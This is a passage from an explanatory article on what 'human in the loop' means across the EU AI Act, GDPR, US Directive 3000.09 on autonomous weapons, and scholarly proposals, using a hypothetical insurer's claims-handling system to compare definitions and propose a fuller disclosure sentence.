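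Article 14 also contains one rule that requires human approval. For certain systems that identify people from biometric data, such as their faces, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. By the causal test, these people are in the loop. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

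Crootof and colleagues objected that the 2021 draft of the Act mentioned the overseer's competence, training and authority only in its preamble. Article 26 of the final Act corrects this by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people who have all three, along with the necessary support.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The insurer may never have to comply, because the list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not settling roof damage claims. If its brochure cites Article 14, a customer should ask whether the insurer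 is legally required to follow the article or has chosen to.

### The dispute over US weapons policy

The US Department of Defense sets its rules for autonomous weapons in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It also requires rigorous testing, and senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not cover cyber weapons, mines or unarmed vehicles.

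Neither the central requirement nor the definitions mention a loop. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) gives the example of "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a chosen target after launch. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it. This category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override.

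Readers have often translated these categories into loop terms, sometimes inaccurately. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) matched supervised weapons to "on the loop" and noted that the directive's "autonomous" category was broader than "out of the loop". A day later, Human Rights Watch's news release *US* (2013) described the directive as requiring a person to be "in-the-loop" for decisions about lethal force. The directive's wording is looser, because a commander could exercise judgement by deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each target. In 2016 American diplomats told the United Nations that this wording was deliberately flexible, because the right level of judgement depends on the situation.

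*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that in June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version by the start of December. The definitions had already become a public issue in February, when the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out over the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons.

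Part of the disagreement is about how specific an operator's selection has to be. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical commander who sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether the commander or the software selected those targets. The insurer would face a milder version of this problem if an adjuster approved "all hail claims from Tuesday's storm" in advance and the model then identified which claims belonged to that storm.

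Another difficulty is whether to classify a weapon by what it can do or by how soldiers use it, since an army can change its rules for using a weapon without altering the weapon. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drone as having an "operator on the loop", because the drone can carry out a whole mission while a person supervises. Yet its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack, which would put the operator in the loop.

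The CSIS paper also argues that the software linking the steps from finding a target to striking it should count as a weapon system in its own right. The SCHUFA case raises a similar question, because in both situations a person may make the final decision after software has done most of the choosing. Crootof and colleagues similarly point out that the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of autonomous weapons, which focuses on selecting and attacking targets, leaves out the people who build and train software that recommends targets.

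Congress may give the existing phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" more force before anyone has settled what it means. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would write the phrase into law.

### One system under different definitions

For comparison, suppose the insurer keeps the same arrangement throughout. It retrains the system monthly and holds automatic payments for 24 hours, and the supervisor opens about 240 of these payments a day. The entry for the US directive is an analogy that treats settlements as targets.

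| Definition | 1,000 referred claims | 9,000 automatic claims |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle sense | In the loop | In the loop, through labels and corrections |
| Aviation's loop of information | In the loop, if the adjuster understands the case | Out of the loop for payments the supervisor hasn't opened |
| Human Rights Watch | In the loop | On the loop, or effectively out of it |
| EU expert group, 2019 | In the loop | In the loop, if someone could stop every payment |
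| European Commission, same day | In the loop | On the loop |
| Out-Law | In the loop, if people intervene at every stage of the lifecycle | In the loop, on the same condition |
| datos.gob.es | In the loop | Not in the loop |
| GDPR Article 22 and the UK Act | Not solely automated, if the review is meaningful | Solely automated, at least for unopened payments |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Semi-autonomous | Autonomous, operator-supervised |
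| Crootof and colleagues | In the loop | In the loop, if the supervisor can intervene in a single decision |
| Baum and Laux | In the loop | On the loop |
| Wilson and colleagues | No loop in the decision, only in retraining | No loop in the decision, only in retraining |

Most of the definitions classify the referred claims the same way. They differ on the automatic ones, which make up nine-tenths of the insurer's work, and a marketing department could find a published definition to support almost any label for them. A customer who reads "human in the loop" should therefore first ask about the cases that nobody has to approve.

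### How law puts people into loops

Companies sometimes add a person for reasons other than improving decisions. Crootof and colleagues argue that a "law of the human in the loop" already exists, much of it accidental, and that it can require, encourage, discourage or prohibit human involvement.

Some of these laws explicitly require a person. The legal scholar Ben Green counted more than forty policies that prescribe human oversight of government algorithms. Colorado requires "meaningful human review" of government decisions that use facial recognition and have legal effects. The reviewers must be trained and have the authority to change the decision. Other laws were not written for AI but still require a person. Road traffic treaties from 1949 and 1968 require every vehicle to have a driver who can control it, and prescription laws allow only certain professionals to write prescriptions.

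Other laws make it cheaper or legally safer for a company to put a person in the loop. Makers of software that supports doctors' decisions can avoid costly regulation by leaving a doctor in the loop. Liability can have the same effect, since courts tend to blame the person in the loop. Crootof and colleagues cite sixteen crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. That was too late for any driver to respond, but a driver was formally in control when each car crashed. Wilson and colleagues add that a proposed EU directive on AI liability excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that one did. The EU later withdrew the proposal.

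The insurer could have similar motives. If its lawyers advised that an adjuster's signature would shift the blame for wrong refusals from the company to the employee, it might require the signature without giving adjusters more time. The adjuster would then be in the loop by the causal test, but the purpose of the signature would be to protect the insurer.

When lawmakers deliberately add a person, they often assume that the person and the machine together will combine the strengths of both. Crootof and colleagues call this the MABA-MABA trap, after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They warn that the combination creates its own problems, such as bungled handovers and missing information, and the experiments on combined performance support the warning.

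"Humans in the Loop" recommends that regulators state what the person is there to do, and it lists nine kinds of role. An insurance adjuster might correct errors, treat claimants with dignity by hearing them out, take responsibility, slow the process down, or just be a "warm body" whose presence preserves a job. These roles can conflict. An adjuster who spends 20 minutes on the phone with an upset claimant treats the claimant with dignity but checks fewer files for errors. A test that only counts the errors adjusters catch would miss the value of that call, so the insurer has to name the role before it can choose a fair test.

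More broadly, Crootof and colleagues advise regulating the whole system of people, software and organisation instead of inserting a person and regulating only that person. The best objection is that rules for a whole system take longer to write and more expertise to enforce. A legislator can write "a trained adjuster must approve every refusal" in one line, and a claimant can check whether it happened. Responsibility can also become so widely shared that nobody answers for a particular refusal. Crootof and colleagues admit that their approach is messy, but they point to railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as fields where regulators have managed it.

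### Whether to drop, sort or tighten the terms

Wilson and colleagues want writers to stop using the loop metaphor for systems that make decisions. They call its use in marketing "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company exaggerates how environmentally friendly it is. Describing a system as "human-in-the-loop" suggests safety without identifying what the person does or whether it has any effect. They draw on Green's argument that oversight policies can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt flawed algorithms. They also reject the fashionable reversal "computers in the loop", because it still reduces a complicated arrangement to a position relative to a loop.

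Under this proposal, companies could mislead people just as easily without the metaphor. The GDPR and the US directive avoid it, yet lawyers argue over "meaningful" and officials over "appropriate". An insurer that could no longer advertise "human-in-the-loop claims handling" might advertise "human-reviewed claims" to describe the same 240 payments. Wilson and colleagues are right that the phrase hides a lot, but replacing it would help only if the replacement had to contain more information.

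Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *Preposition Salad*, propose sorting the existing terms instead. Their full title lists humans and AI in, on, over, along and under "the loop". They argue that inconsistent use of such terms leaves readers unsure what kind of oversight or collaboration a writer means. Their framework links the terms to the mechanisms by which people and AI interact, so that a reader can see how the work is divided without relying on the preposition.

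An older scheme by Parasuraman and colleagues suggests what this could look like at the insurer. It has four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting. For a referred claim, the model reads the photographs and estimates the damage, an adjuster sets the sum, and the payment software sends the money. For an automatic claim, software does all four, and the supervisor can interrupt the payment.

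A description of how tasks are divided is much more informative than a label, but the division can stay the same while the quality of the work falls sharply. An adjuster with 12 minutes and the original photographs has the same task as one with 30 seconds and a summary. Sorting the terms also helps only if people adopt them, and companies that benefit from the confusion have little reason to do so unless a customer or regulator insists.

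Baum and Laux would keep the terms but define them more strictly, as would Chiodo and colleagues in a different way. This preserves a short name for the important difference between a payment that waits for a person and one that doesn't. It is probably the best of the three proposals for research papers, since an author can state the definition once and apply it throughout.

It works less well in advertising and contracts, partly because the strict definitions disagree about mandatory sign-offs. A more serious problem, which Baum and Laux acknowledge, is that whether a person is in the loop depends on where the process begins and ends. Crootof and colleagues use a lift as an example. Nobody has been in the loop for moving a lift to a floor since lift operators disappeared, but every passenger is in the loop if the process includes choosing the floor. The insurer could define its process as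 "settling referred claims" and truthfully report that a person is in the loop for 100% of them. A stricter definition wouldn't prevent this unless the insurer also had to report how many claims the process leaves out.

### A sentence to use instead of the label

The three proposals are compatible if the label comes with a description. Wilson and colleagues want future research to establish who is involved, where they are positioned, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. A contract or paper can cover most of this in one sentence that states the lifecycle stage, the process, the person, their power, the timing and the evidence.

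Each part prevents a misunderstanding described above. The stage separates people who label data from people who decide claims. If a company has to state the process and its share of all cases, it can't count only the cases that people review. Naming the person and their training addresses the lawyers' question about competence. The power distinguishes setting a sum from stopping a payment, and the timing shows whether the software goes ahead if nobody acts. The evidence shows whether any of this has been tested, and "not yet measured" is an acceptable entry if it is true.

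The general form is: "During [stage], in [process and its share of cases], [person] can or must [power] by [time, and what happens otherwise]; [evidence, with its date]." For the insurer's referred claims, with the invented audit results used earlier, it would read:

> During operation, the model refers 1,000 of the 10,000 claims it handles each day to trained adjusters. An adjuster with the full file must set the settlement amount before the insurer pays, and the claim stays open until one does. In a blind audit of 400 referred claims in November 2026, adjusters corrected 60% of the model's wrong proposals and overturned 4% of its correct ones.

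The insurer would need a separate sentence for the other claims, and it is the one a brochure would be most likely to omit:

> During operation, a supervisor can stop a payment on the other 9,000 claims a day within 24 hours on working days, after which the insurer pays automatically. The supervisor opens about 240 of these claims a day. A random audit of 3,000 claims in November 2026 found errors in 2%. The insurer has not yet measured how many errors the supervisor stops.
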